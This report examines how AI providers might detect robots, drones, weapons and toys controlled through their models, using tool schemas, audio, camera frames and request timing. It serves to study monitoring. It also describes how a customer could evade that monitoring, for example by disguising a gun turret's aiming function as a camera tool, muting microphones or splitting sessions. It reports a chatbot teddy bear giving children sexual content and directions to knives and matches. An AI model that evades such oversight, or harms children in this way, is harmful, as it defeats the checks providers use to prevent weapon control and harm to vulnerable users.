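A schema is the customer's unverified description of what a function does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares the description of a tool that the model receives with the code that runs. The two are inconsistent if the described function does not match the one in the code, or if running the code has effects that the description does not disclose. One example is a tool described as searching local and cloud files when its code searches only local ones. Another is the description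 "process local files", which could cover anything from searching files to deleting them. A laboratory robot's function called `process_sample` would be just as hard to interpret, even if its developer was not hiding anything. The provider has the description, but in live use it usually has no access to the code.

Customers have a reason to describe their tools accurately. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) explains that a model cannot observe a tool's implementation, so it chooses mainly by how well the description fits the request. If a customer disguised a gripper as `send_email`, the model would rarely choose it when asked to pick something up.

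A customer can give a tool a false name without impairing the model's control of the device, as long as the real device works the same way as the one named. A camera mount and a gun turret both turn horizontally and vertically, so a model could aim either through a function that mentions only the camera. Tool results are somewhat harder to falsify because the model needs roughly correct positions to do its job. But it seldom needs the battery voltage, motor temperature or serial number, so a customer who wanted to hide the hardware could leave out many of the details that best identify it.

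A provider may also have received the code, if the customer used its model to write the connector. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools from public MCP servers for the UK AI Security Institute. Of the servers created in February 2026, 62% showed signs of AI assistance in their first month. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers in the whole collection. Anthropic may therefore have processed the code behind many tools before the first live call. It could in principle compare D with C, if it had kept the earlier traffic and could connect it with the later account.

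Stein's study also indicates how well software can sort tools by their descriptions. A Claude model read each tool's name, description and parameters, along with a summary of the server, and assigned the tool to a category. The categories came from NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which grew out of a US government workshop with about 140 experts, and they include "physical extensions", such as robotic arms and laboratory tools. Human validators agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts. In those cases, they agreed on the narrower category 85% of the time. These figures imply agreement on both for about 69% of tools, averaged across all kinds of tools, not just physical ones.

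Drone navigation was among the few high-stakes uses that Stein found in public servers. But general-purpose tools, such as those that run any program or operate a browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months of the study. Stein concedes that the method cannot meaningfully classify what people do with these tools, so a robot controlled through one can easily go unnoticed. If the model moves an arm by calling `execute_command` with the name of a script, the schema describes only a computer terminal, and the provider would have to recognise the arm from the script's name or output.

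### Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls

Unlike public tool repositories, a provider's traffic contains the calls that models make. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, is one study of such calls. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API traffic of thousands of customers between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude assessed each call in context, including the system prompt and the conversation up to that point.

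Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it appeared to be operating independently. The researchers relied on Claude's general judgement rather than rigid definitions of each level, so that it could take account of circumstances they had not foreseen. They grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each. They advise using the scores to compare actions.

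Most of the results were reassuring:

- Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. No other field made up more than a few per cent.
- In 80% of calls, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- In 73%, a human appeared to be involved in some way.
- Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

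The first figure is the least informative for someone looking for robots, because a call to edit a file counts as software engineering whether the file contains a web page or a drone's flight code. The largest category may therefore include much of the engineering work on robots. The irreversibility figure is hard to apply to machines. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. A robot arm that has moved a bottle can usually move it back, so the call might count as reversible even though the arm could break the bottle.

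Anthropic acknowledges that the sample also favours agents that make many calls. If the greenhouse rover called `drive` every ten seconds, it would have 360 chances an hour to enter the sample. The script that aligned Anthropic's laser could run all day without adding another chance to be sampled.

### The sodium cluster

The clearest physical case in the published table is a cluster titled "Relocate metallic sodium and reactive chemical containers in laboratory settings". Sodium reacts violently with water and gives off hydrogen, which can ignite. The cluster's average risk score was 4.8, second only to the 6.0 for a cluster about planting hidden code to steal access keys. The sodium cluster's autonomy score was 2.9, so the agents appeared to be following fairly explicit instructions, as they might if a chemist told a robot which jar to put on which shelf.

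There may have been no robot. The calls could have moved jars in a simulated laboratory, or come from a safety test that checked whether a model would put sodium next to a sink. "Relocate" might also mean changing a container's location in an inventory database while a person moved the container itself. The title summarizes many calls and fits all of these possibilities.

The high risk score is a reason to suspect that the sodium calls came from a test. People who test a model's safety choose dangerous situations on purpose, so their tests tend to appear near the top when clusters are ranked by risk. Anthropic expected many of its riskiest clusters to be evaluations, though it did not say whether this was one of them. The study also left out clusters with too few customers, which suggests that more than one customer made the sodium calls. They could be several customers running the same public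 test or several laboratories with similar robots.

Tool results could have helped show whether a robot was involved, but the published table gives only the title and the two scores. A jar's measured weight or the force on a gripper would suggest a robot, while "1 row updated" would suggest a database instead.

### What the study's limits mean for finding a robot

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they could see little, and most of the gaps matter more for machines than for software. They had to analyse calls one at a time. Claude could read the conversation before each call, which might include the results of earlier calls, but the call's own result would normally arrive with the next request. A `move_object` call at the start of a job would come with a schema and hardly any telemetry, so it might be impossible to tell from a call in a game. The same call an hour later could follow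 pages of sensor readings.

The company also had "no reliable way" to join separate API requests into sessions. It could do so for Claude Code, its own product, but API customers design their own agents, and the provider does not know how those agents are structured. If an account sends 360 `drive` calls in an hour, they could come from one rover working steadily, 360 rovers making one move each, or an automated test with no rover.

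A provider can sometimes use repeated text to link requests from the same session. Software commonly resends the whole conversation, so a request that begins with the full text of an earlier one probably belongs to the same session. The match fails if the software trims old messages to save money, replaces them with a summary or passes part of the job to a second agent. It also fails if the software starts a new conversation for every instruction, as the greenhouse rover's might whenever the gardener types something. A customer could also divide the work deliberately. If the provider cannot connect the request that ordered a movement with the one that reported the new position, it cannot compare them to check whether the machine carried out the model's command.

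Even with complete sessions, the researchers could not separate real actions from simulated ones. For example, they could not tell whether the trades Claude ordered ever took place. They also believed that many apparent data thefts were evaluations. A count of robot calls made in the same way would include every simulated arm and every safety test that used robotics vocabulary, and it would miss physical robots whose traffic contained no such vocabulary.

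Human supervision was also difficult to judge because a conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing anything, for example when an agent is moderating somebody's message. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right when it classified no human as involved, but it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. For privacy reasons, it could not inspect the underlying customer data by hand, and it validated the classifications against internal data where it could.

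A robot that works among people could easily be mistaken for one with a human supervisor. If a visitor to the greenhouse says "stop there, I need to get past" and the rover's software transcribes it, the request contains what looks like an instruction from a supervisor. Someone reading the traffic could also miss real supervision if a person approves each command on the customer's side, since those approvals may not appear in the requests.

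## What can voice and camera streams reveal?

When a visitor to the greenhouse says "stop there", the rover's software can turn the words into text on board and send only the text. If it streams the audio instead, the provider also receives whatever else the microphone picks up, such as the sound of the visitor's voice, the echo off the glass and the whine of the wheel motors. The audio can therefore reveal a motor that the developer didn't mention in the tool schema. However, much of this extra evidence is lost on the way to the model, and some of it never leaves the machine.

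### From the microphone to the model

The device first needs a rule for when to listen. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of talking toys that use different rules. One toy records only while the child holds down a button. Another waits for a wake word and keeps recording for 10 seconds after the child stops speaking. A third listens all the time and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. A toy with a button might send a provider a few seconds of speech, while one that always listens could send a good deal of household noise.

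According to OpenAI's documentation, its Realtime API for live spoken conversation accepts either 24,000 sound samples a second or one of two telephone formats, which use 8,000. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the limits are 12,000 Hz and 4,000 Hz. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* gives a native input rate of 16,000 samples a second for a similar service, so its limit is 8,000 Hz. Speech is intelligible in all these formats, and some machinery is audible. For example, a two-bladed propeller turning 9,000 times a minute hums at 300 Hz, with overtones above that. The telephone formats would lose motor whine above 4,000 Hz.

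The customer can then have OpenAI filter out noise, with one setting for a microphone close to the speaker and another for one across the room. Such filters are built to remove steady sounds like a motor's hum. The model receives the filtered audio, but OpenAI applies the filter after the audio reaches its servers, so it could in principle run a separate detector on the unfiltered sound. This would not be possible if the device had already filtered the audio, as many phones and conference microphones do.

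Next, software detects when someone starts and stops talking. In its simplest mode it relies on volume, and by default new speech cancels any answer in progress. A bang may be loud enough to count as speech, so a noisy machine could keep interrupting the model's answers. Developers of noisy machines have an innocent reason to filter the sound heavily or mute the microphone while the machine is running.

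The model processes audio directly and responds with speech, tool calls or both. Transcription of the user's speech is off by default. When it is turned on, a separate speech-recognition model produces the transcript, which OpenAI advises customers to treat as a rough guide because it may differ from how the voice model interpreted the audio. A classifier that reads only transcripts therefore checks an approximation of the conversation.

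What survives depends on the settings, but a typical outcome would be:

| In the room | Unfiltered audio | After noise reduction | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Yes | Yes, often clearer | Mostly, with errors |
| Who is speaking | Yes, as a voice | Mostly | At best a label such as "speaker 2" |
| Room echo | Yes | Weakened | No |
| Motor noise | If the microphone is close enough | Often removed | No |
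| Gunfire | Yes, probably distorted | Perhaps in part | Only if someone mentions it |

Transcription can also add things that nobody said. Miko 3, a small wheeled robot for children, displays a transcript of what it hears. When one of PIRG's researchers said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot transcribed this as "CS GO Dance" and began to talk about *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. Murray and colleagues got the same error with several researchers, including when they had set the user's age to 5. A classifier that detects talk of shooting might have flagged the request to dance.

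### Recognising a machine by its sound

Software is good at identifying everyday sounds under test conditions. ESC-50, a standard test that Karol Piczak published in 2015, has 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes, including helicopters, chainsaws, vacuum cleaners and fireworks. People classified about 81% of the recordings correctly, and by 2021 the best neural networks exceeded 95%.

A provider's audio would be much harder to classify than the ESC-50 recordings. Each of those belongs to one of 50 known classes, so the test doesn't include sounds that fit none of them. It also doesn't require the software to pick out a motor behind someone talking, or after filtering meant to remove the motor's sound. ESC-50 has no class for gunfire or small drones, so the 95% doesn't measure the chance of recognising either in a customer's voice session.

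What audio reveals depends as much on the microphone's position as on the software. A microphone on a drone would pick up mostly propeller noise, so the operator is more likely to speak into a headset or a phone on the ground. The provider would then receive the sound of the operator's surroundings, while the drone might be a kilometre away. Sound is most informative about a machine when it is next to the person commanding it.

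For such a machine, audio could help show whether anything physically moved, which tool results often don't. If every 10-second `drive` call is followed by 10 seconds of motor whine, a real motor is probably running, because a simulator makes no noise in the room. A single whine might come from a fan, but 30 whines that start and stop with the commands would be hard to explain without a motor. The provider would need the tool calls and the unfiltered sound from the same session, with accurate times for both.

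OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not mention any such analysis in their published descriptions of these voice services. They mostly treat background sound as a nuisance. Microsoft's *Voice live API reference* lists noise reduction and echo cancellation among the main features. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, OpenAI disclosed that the safety behaviour of GPT-4o, an earlier model, became less reliable with background noise and echoes. A provider could analyse background sound without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that any provider does.

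OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of voice monitoring, though it covers the voice models in ChatGPT, not the API. OpenAI checks what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. The system can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message, or end the conversation. OpenAI also reports test scores for how safely the models responded. On difficult recordings from real users, the score for illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 with the older voice model to 0.97 with the new one. These scores don't measure how often OpenAI would notice that a voice came from beside a machine.

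### What a camera frame adds

Live video reaches a model as a series of still pictures. Google accepts at most one frame a second, and Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* recommends 768 by 768 pixels. At that rate, the greenhouse rover moves 30 centimetres between frames, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 15 metres.

The viewpoint is often the first clue to what the model is controlling. A camera moving at knee height might be on a wheeled robot, a robot dog or a child's scooter. A view straight down from 40 metres suggests a drone, but a crane or a mapping program could produce the same picture. An analyst can check motion in the video against the model's commands, as with range-finder readings. After the rover drives forward, the plants ahead should look larger, and after it turns right, they should shift to the left.

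The camera images may show part of the machine. If the same two metal fingers appear at the bottom of every frame while the background changes, the camera is almost certainly mounted on an arm with a gripper, real or simulated. A rifle barrel in the same position is weaker evidence of an armed machine, because first-person shooting games show one there too, usually with a crosshair in the middle of the screen. A crosshair alone is weaker still, since the camera image from Berman and colleagues' robot dog also had one.

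Camera streams can miss small details and brief events. With a 90-degree field of view, a frame 768 pixels wide covers a width of 100 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A person half a metre across is then about four pixels wide, which is too few to tell a rifle from a rake. A muzzle flash lasts a few milliseconds, so a camera that takes one frame a second will usually miss it. The provider could receive one frame from before a shot and another from after it, with only the audio capturing the shot.

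### The voice-commanded rifle

Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* describes a video that spread on social media in January 2025. In it, an engineer known online as STS 3D stands beside a motorised rifle mount about the size of a washing machine. The engineer says, "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right", and tells it to respond accordingly. The mount swings almost at once and the rifle fires to both sides, apparently using blanks. A cheerful synthetic voice then offers further help.

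The engineer had connected the rifle to OpenAI's Realtime API, which he named in the caption of his TikTok post. *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* reproduces the caption and reports that when he thanked the gun for saving them, it answered, "I'm glad I could help!" His videos also showed simulated lasers.

How he made the connection is not public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes the API as interpreting his speech and returning directions that the machine could follow. The simplest arrangement would be for the model to call a function that takes a direction and a number of shots. The model would have to turn "front left" and "front right" into two angles, perhaps -45 and 45 degrees, infer that "respond accordingly" meant shooting, and call the function twice. Ordinary software on the mount could then aim and fire the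 gun. The engineer might instead have programmed several firing patterns in advance, so that the model only had to choose one by name.

Either way, the model was doing task planning, and it didn't need a camera because the spoken command contained the directions. This is one of very few public examples of a model controlling a real gun live.

OpenAI's servers must have received the command as audio or text, and probably the function descriptions too. If the microphone stayed open and nothing filtered its audio, they also received the sound of the shots. A report of an attack, followed by a call to a function that takes a direction and then a series of bangs, would be strong evidence. But if the firing pattern had been given a bland name and the microphone had closed during the answer, the only evidence would have been one odd sentence.

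In *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, Tangermann quotes OpenAI's reply when Futurism asked about the video. The company said it had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and had told the developer to stop "ahead of receiving your inquiry". It also pointed to its rules on weapons and personal safety, but did not explain how it had found him.

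It is easy to read too much into "proactively" here. OpenAI said only that its discovery came before an email from a reporter, who was writing because the video was already popular. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had viewed the video, but Gizmodo may have inferred this, since the statement it quotes doesn't mention a video.

It is reasonable to think that the video alerted OpenAI. It was going viral, its caption named OpenAI's product, and OpenAI's action became public in the same week that the video began to draw wide attention. The engineer had presumably tested the voice control before filming, so OpenAI's servers would have handled earlier sessions, but no one has reported an earlier warning. However, OpenAI was monitoring its API at the time, and the spoken command is about as blatant as such traffic gets, so a classifier could have flagged one of the test sessions days before a staff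 member reviewed it.

OpenAI could also have seen the video first and then used API traffic to find the account. The video shows a face, a gun and a username, but OpenAI had to know which API account to shut off. If it was in another name, an employee who saw the video might have found the account by searching recent traffic for the words of the command. The public record doesn't show whether this happened.

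### Films, games and shooting ranges

The sound of a weapon can be ambiguous. The rifle was real but apparently firing blanks, and a listener could not tell from audio of the bang whether a bullet had left the barrel.

Any part of this evidence can also appear in an innocent session. Someone playing a war game may well tell a voice assistant that an attack is coming from the left while gunfire plays on the television. Tabletop players might ask a model to act as the ship's computer and give it a `fire` function that rolls dice. A customer at a shooting range could use a voice assistant to keep score while real rifles fire a few metres away. A film crew might use a voice assistant to turn a motorised camera mount.

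The dice game and the soundtrack are easier to rule out than the range. The dice game would return a number between 1 and 6, and a soundtrack would not start and stop with the model's tool calls. At the range, the gunfire is real, and the motors might be too if they move the targets. Even a well-designed detector would encounter many such sessions for each real weapon, because games are far more common than voice-controlled rifles.

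### The teddy bear that PIRG tested

Ten months after the rifle case, OpenAI acted against another physical product that used voice, and the order of events is clearer here. The product was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. PIRG bought one along with three other AI toys and talked to it, sometimes for up to an hour.

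Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and in longer conversations it became sexually explicit. Murray and colleagues were surprised that it kept introducing sexual topics they had not raised. Before their report came out on 13 November 2025, OpenAI told them that it gave companies tools to detect harmful content and monitored its services for violations. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later. FoloToy then took all its products off sale for a safety audit, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*.

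The timing leaves little doubt that PIRG's report prompted the suspension. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had missed the bear, since a classifier might have flagged some of the conversations without anyone acting on them. The conversations were also harder to judge from the traffic than in person. The testers were adults with adult voices, and an adult may discuss sex with a chatbot without anyone being harmed. These conversations were alarming because the chatbot was in a teddy bear, which OpenAI could have learned from the bear's standing instructions if FoloToy had described the product there.

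Some of the worst material may never have reached OpenAI. FoloToy's customers could use a web page to switch the bear, Kumma, to another company's model. Kumma was running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, when it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Several news reports overlooked the change of model. A child could therefore have one conversation with the bear on OpenAI's servers and the next on another company's, and neither company would receive both.

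### After the suspension

Kumma was back on sale within two weeks, reportedly with newer OpenAI models. According to *AI toys for kids* (2025), a blog post that quotes NBC News, FoloToy's chief executive told NBC that the company was now partly using GPT-5, but OpenAI insisted that FoloToy was still banned.

The disagreement was still going on in March 2026, when PIRG published a follow-up. FoloToy claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* considers three explanations: FoloToy was lying, it had opened an account under a new name, or it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. FoloToy could also have been buying access through a reseller. In every case except lying, the toy would be using an OpenAI model, but a search for FoloToy's name among OpenAI's customers would find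 nothing.

The same difficulty arose with the Smart AI Bunny, a toy rabbit that the Shenzhen company Alilo advertised as running on GPT-4o mini. PIRG recorded the rabbit discussing a sexual topic, and Harding asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. It was still investigating whether Alilo's traffic ran over its API.

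OpenAI knew the toy's name, its maker, the model it was advertised as using and the kind of thing it said, but still could not immediately tell whether it was serving the toy. A domain is account information, so it would not identify the toy if Alilo used another company's account. OpenAI would have had to search for a distinctive phrase in the rabbit's instructions or speech to find it by content. PIRG's recording supplied an example of the speech, but a common chatbot answer could have come from thousands of products, and the advertisement might have been false.

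Such toys may be falsely advertised. PIRG found more than 20 that claimed to use OpenAI's systems and five that claimed to use Google's, which appears to break Google's terms. According to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, some misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' models. The label on a toy's box is therefore unverified, like the description in a tool schema.

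PIRG also tested how much the providers ask developers before granting access. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. But NBC News found that Anthropic didn't show its extra guidelines on products for minors to developers who signed up as individuals instead of organisations. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

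PIRG's simulated toy bear had no physical body or speaker, and no child was using it. Its instructions could have been nearly identical to those of a bear sold in shops, so a provider that flagged it as a toy would have correctly identified its purpose but wrongly assumed that a physical toy existed.

### Outside reports and traffic

PIRG's testers could ask the toy whatever they liked, and because they were holding it, they didn't need to infer its speaker and stuffed body from a list of functions. But they had to rely on the maker for the name of the model, which OpenAI was better placed to check. The investigation of Alilo needed both kinds of knowledge, and it began with what the testers knew.

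Anyone can buy a talking toy, so other groups can run similar tests. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) covers tests of three, including Miko 3, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and rates the overall risk of such toys "unacceptable".

Outsiders probably find these devices before OpenAI does less often than the public cases suggest. If a classifier had flagged a gun turret and OpenAI had quietly closed the account, the public might never have heard about it. Journalists mainly ask companies about products that are already public. One rifle and a few toys can't show what share of physical devices OpenAI finds through its own monitoring, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

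Outside discovery will also work less well for weapons than it has for toys. FoloToy wanted customers and STS 3D wanted viewers, but someone building a weapon in secret has no reason to sell it or post it on TikTok. A consumer group will never get to test it, and there will be no public video, the most useful clue that a session belonged to a rifle. The provider may then have only the traffic to go on.

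## What can timing and request patterns reveal?

A provider knows when a request arrived, how large it was, what kind of software sent it and which internet address it came from, even without reading the request. These facts are harder to disguise than a function name. Someone who builds a gun turret can call its aiming function `pan_camera` and mute the microphone, but the turret still takes time to turn, which can delay the next request.

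### The pause while something moves

The delay between a tool call and its result is the signal most closely tied to physical movement. The provider's servers can record when the model finished writing the call and when the next request arrived. The gap includes network travel in both directions, processing by the customer's own software and the time the function took to run. A database can find a row in a few milliseconds, so nearly all of the gap in that case is network time. A robot arm might take four seconds to lift a crate onto a shelf.

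A single four-second gap between a command and its result means very little. Many web services take that long, compiling a program can take minutes, and a person who approves each call may take two seconds or an hour. A series of gaps is more useful, especially if the provider compares them with the numbers in the calls, which requires reading a little content. Suppose the greenhouse rover receives commands to drive for 2, 5 and 10 seconds, and the results come back after 2.3, 5.3 and 10.3 seconds. Those delays fit a machine that moves for the commanded time, but they also fit a simulator running in real time, or a programmer's stand-in function that waits for the requested number of seconds and returns "ok".

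A robot arm can leave a more distinctive timing pattern because the model usually specifies a position but not how long the move should take. If the arm speeds up and brakes at 1 metre per second squared and never reaches its top speed, it needs about 0.63 seconds to move 10 centimetres and 1.26 seconds to move 40, because the time grows with the square root of the distance. Few web services have delays that follow this pattern, though a good simulator of the same arm would reproduce it.

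A short gap between a call and its result doesn't rule out a robot either. The customer's software can return "ok" as soon as the motor controller accepts a command, and leave the model to check on the movement later. To measure the gap, the provider must also match the request that carries the result with the one that produced the call, and Anthropic had no reliable way to do this for its API customers.

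### Rhythm, hours, software and addresses

Other signals are easier to collect and even easier to misread:

| Signal | A machine that could produce it | An innocent process that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | A rover that sends a photo every ten seconds | A scheduled job that checks a website every ten seconds |
| Session length | A drone that lands after 25 minutes for a new battery | A cloud job that stops at a fixed time limit |
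| Time of day | A factory arm that works two shifts | A support chatbot that is busy during the same hours |
| Client software | A small onboard computer running Linux | A rented server with the same processor and system |
| Many addresses on one account | Talking toys in several hundred homes | A phone app with several hundred users |

Very exact intervals between requests are, if anything, evidence against live control. A scheduled job starts at fixed times, regardless of what happened before. A robot whose software waits for each answer and finishes each movement before asking for another will send requests at uneven intervals, because some answers and movements take longer than others. The provider knows how long its own model took to respond, so it can subtract that time from each interval and examine what remains.

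The hours of use are more informative when tracked over months. In the northern hemisphere, an outdoor robot that needs daylight for its camera would start work earlier in June than in March, while an office chatbot would not. Software that monitors solar panels would show the same seasonal shift as the robot.

Request sizes can also form a pattern. Berman and colleagues' robot-dog software resent every earlier camera frame with each turn, so each request would have been larger than the last by roughly one picture. But AI agents that operate a web browser often work from screenshots, and if their software resends them all, a provider would see the same steady growth in request size even though no robot is involved.

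The provider can learn about client software from how it opens an encrypted connection. The program first lists the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. Tools called JA3 and JA4 condense this list into a short fingerprint. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns AI agents that employees run without permission, these fingerprints characterise the library that opened the connection. A rover and a student's laptop that use the same Python library could therefore have the same fingerprint.

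The fingerprint is better at exposing a false label. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found large numbers of bots that claimed to be ordinary web browsers. The opening of each connection showed that it came from a much simpler program. The 2026 study combines connection fingerprints with request headers, timing and behaviour in the browser to try to identify which AI agent is visiting a website. A website's server is in much the same position as a model provider's, since both receive the agent's requests directly. But a website can also observe how a browser behaves on its pages, and that evidence isn't available for a rover because it has no browser.

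One account used from many addresses might mean a fleet of machines, a stolen key, or staff working from home. A single vehicle on a mobile network can also change addresses as it travels, and so can a phone on a train. Many commercial products would not show this signal, because a careful company does not put its API key inside a device that strangers can take apart. Instead, its devices contact the company's own server, which contacts the provider. Five hundred rovers would then share the address and connection fingerprint of one server in a data centre.

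### Robot movements in encrypted traffic

Researchers have tested how much these signals reveal by acting as eavesdroppers on the network. This is harder than the provider's job because eavesdroppers cannot decrypt the traffic and can see only the size, direction and timing of packets, the small units in which data travels.

*On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals what a robot arm is doing. The researchers connected a Kinova Gen3 arm to a workstation by cable and encrypted the link. They wrote scripts that made the arm pick up and place an object, pour water, turn on a switch or press a key. They then recorded the encrypted packets and tried to identify the action, using methods that other researchers had developed to work out which website a person is visiting. A random guess among the four actions would be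 right about a quarter of the time.

*Can You Still See Me?* (2022) studied a remotely controlled industrial robot making movements typical of a warehouse. The researchers varied the delay on the link and made it lose some packets to imitate a real network. They found that the number of packets per second, followed over time, was not enough to tell the movements apart, so they also examined which rhythms were present in the traffic at each moment.

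Both experiments support the idea that a robot's movements show up in its traffic, but a model provider rarely receives this kind of traffic. The researchers recorded the link between a robot and the computer that controls it, which carries commands and feedback continually while the arm moves. That link is usually on the customer's side. A hosted model might order the whole pouring movement with one tool call and receive one result when the glass is full. The provider would then have two timestamps, but not the timing pattern that could distinguish pouring from pressing a key.

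The scripts also made the task easier, because a scripted arm pours in nearly the same way every time. A model that receives a new image before each step may make three calls for a job one time and seven the next.

### Chatbots, agents and household devices

The same approach works on chatbots because many services send each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters but usually not how many there are. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an eavesdropper who works out how packet length relates to token length, uses the steady pace of generation to estimate how many tokens each packet holds, and then infers the text from the resulting sequence of word lengths.

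Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI*. *Whisper Leak* (2025) extended topic inference to 28 models, using packet sizes and the time between packets. The researchers did not evaluate conversations of more than one turn, which they expected to leak more. Of the defences they tested, sending tokens in batches of at least five was highly effective for most models, though surprisingly less so for GPT-4o mini. Adding dummy packets gave moderate protection and doubled or tripled the data sent.

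A provider doesn't need the word-length trick because it already has the words, but the broader finding that activity shapes traffic even when nobody can read it still applies. The research on AI agents is closer to a robot's case. An agent alternates between thinking, calling tools and waiting, and the rhythm differs from agent to agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used prompts written to trigger each agent's main functions, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained a neural network to recognise the agent from it. The method, AgentPrint, reached an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of real cases that a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The paper then used people's patterns of agent use over time to infer private facts about them.

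*Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a large benchmark in which software identified the model behind the traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy, meaning accuracy averaged so that every model counts equally. According to the paper, such results require a recording point on the network and separate training for each agent and each provider. A model company already has the recording point, but to train the software it would need traffic that it knew came from robots.

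Research on household devices is older and covers more hardware. *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024) divides one branch of it, device fingerprinting, into recognising a device, recognising what the device is doing, and finding hidden devices. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), on what can be inferred from a home's encrypted wireless traffic, cites a system that told network cards apart with 99.53% accuracy by how their Wi-Fi signals changed on the way to the receiver. A distant model provider could not use that method, because the radio signal ends at the router.

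Much of the rest is unavailable to the provider for a similar reason. An observer in the home can record everything a camera sends, including its update checks and messages to the manufacturer, but the provider receives only the traffic addressed to the model.

### Strangers in the traffic

The Kinova researchers knew that every recording came from their arm and showed one of four actions, a setup researchers call a closed world. In an open world, most traffic may belong to no category in the classifier's training data. A classifier trained only on the four arm actions, and forced to choose among them, would label a coffee machine's traffic as pouring water or pressing a key.

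Household studies have worked on part of that problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) cites a 2017 paper on detecting unauthorised devices. But a homeowner can list the dozen devices that belong on the network and treat anything else as suspicious, while a provider has no such list. New customers with unfamiliar software arrive every day, and nearly all of them are legitimate, so unfamiliarity alone is almost no reason for suspicion.

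No published study appears to have tested whether a provider can detect robots from the timing of API requests. The figures for chatbots and agents cannot substitute for such a study because none of them measures the difference between a robot and a slow web service.

The test would not be especially hard to run. Berman and colleagues had models attempt the same task with a robot dog in a simulator and in an office, which provides a useful matched pair. The half of the data that doesn't involve physical machines would need to include real-time simulators, browser agents that send screenshots, scheduled jobs and tools that wait for human approval. The final test should also use robots that were absent from the classifier's training data. Otherwise, a good score might only mean that the classifier had learned patterns specific to one robot dog's software.

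### How laboratories use patterns to catch copying

Providers have experience using patterns and metadata to find customers who are distilling their models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a standard technique, but Anthropic and OpenAI try to stop competitors from using it covertly on their models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

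Anthropic used correlated IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to identify who was behind the campaigns, and in some cases other companies corroborated its attribution. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods, which suggested that someone was spreading one large job across them. The content of the prompts also mattered. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst would look harmless by itself, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

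A provider can check a suspicion against events outside the traffic. In the MiniMax case, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider that knew roughly where a suspected drone fleet was could compare the timing of its requests with the local weather. Requests that stopped whenever the wind rose above 40 kilometres an hour would suggest aircraft, although requests from a company that books balloon rides might follow the same pattern.

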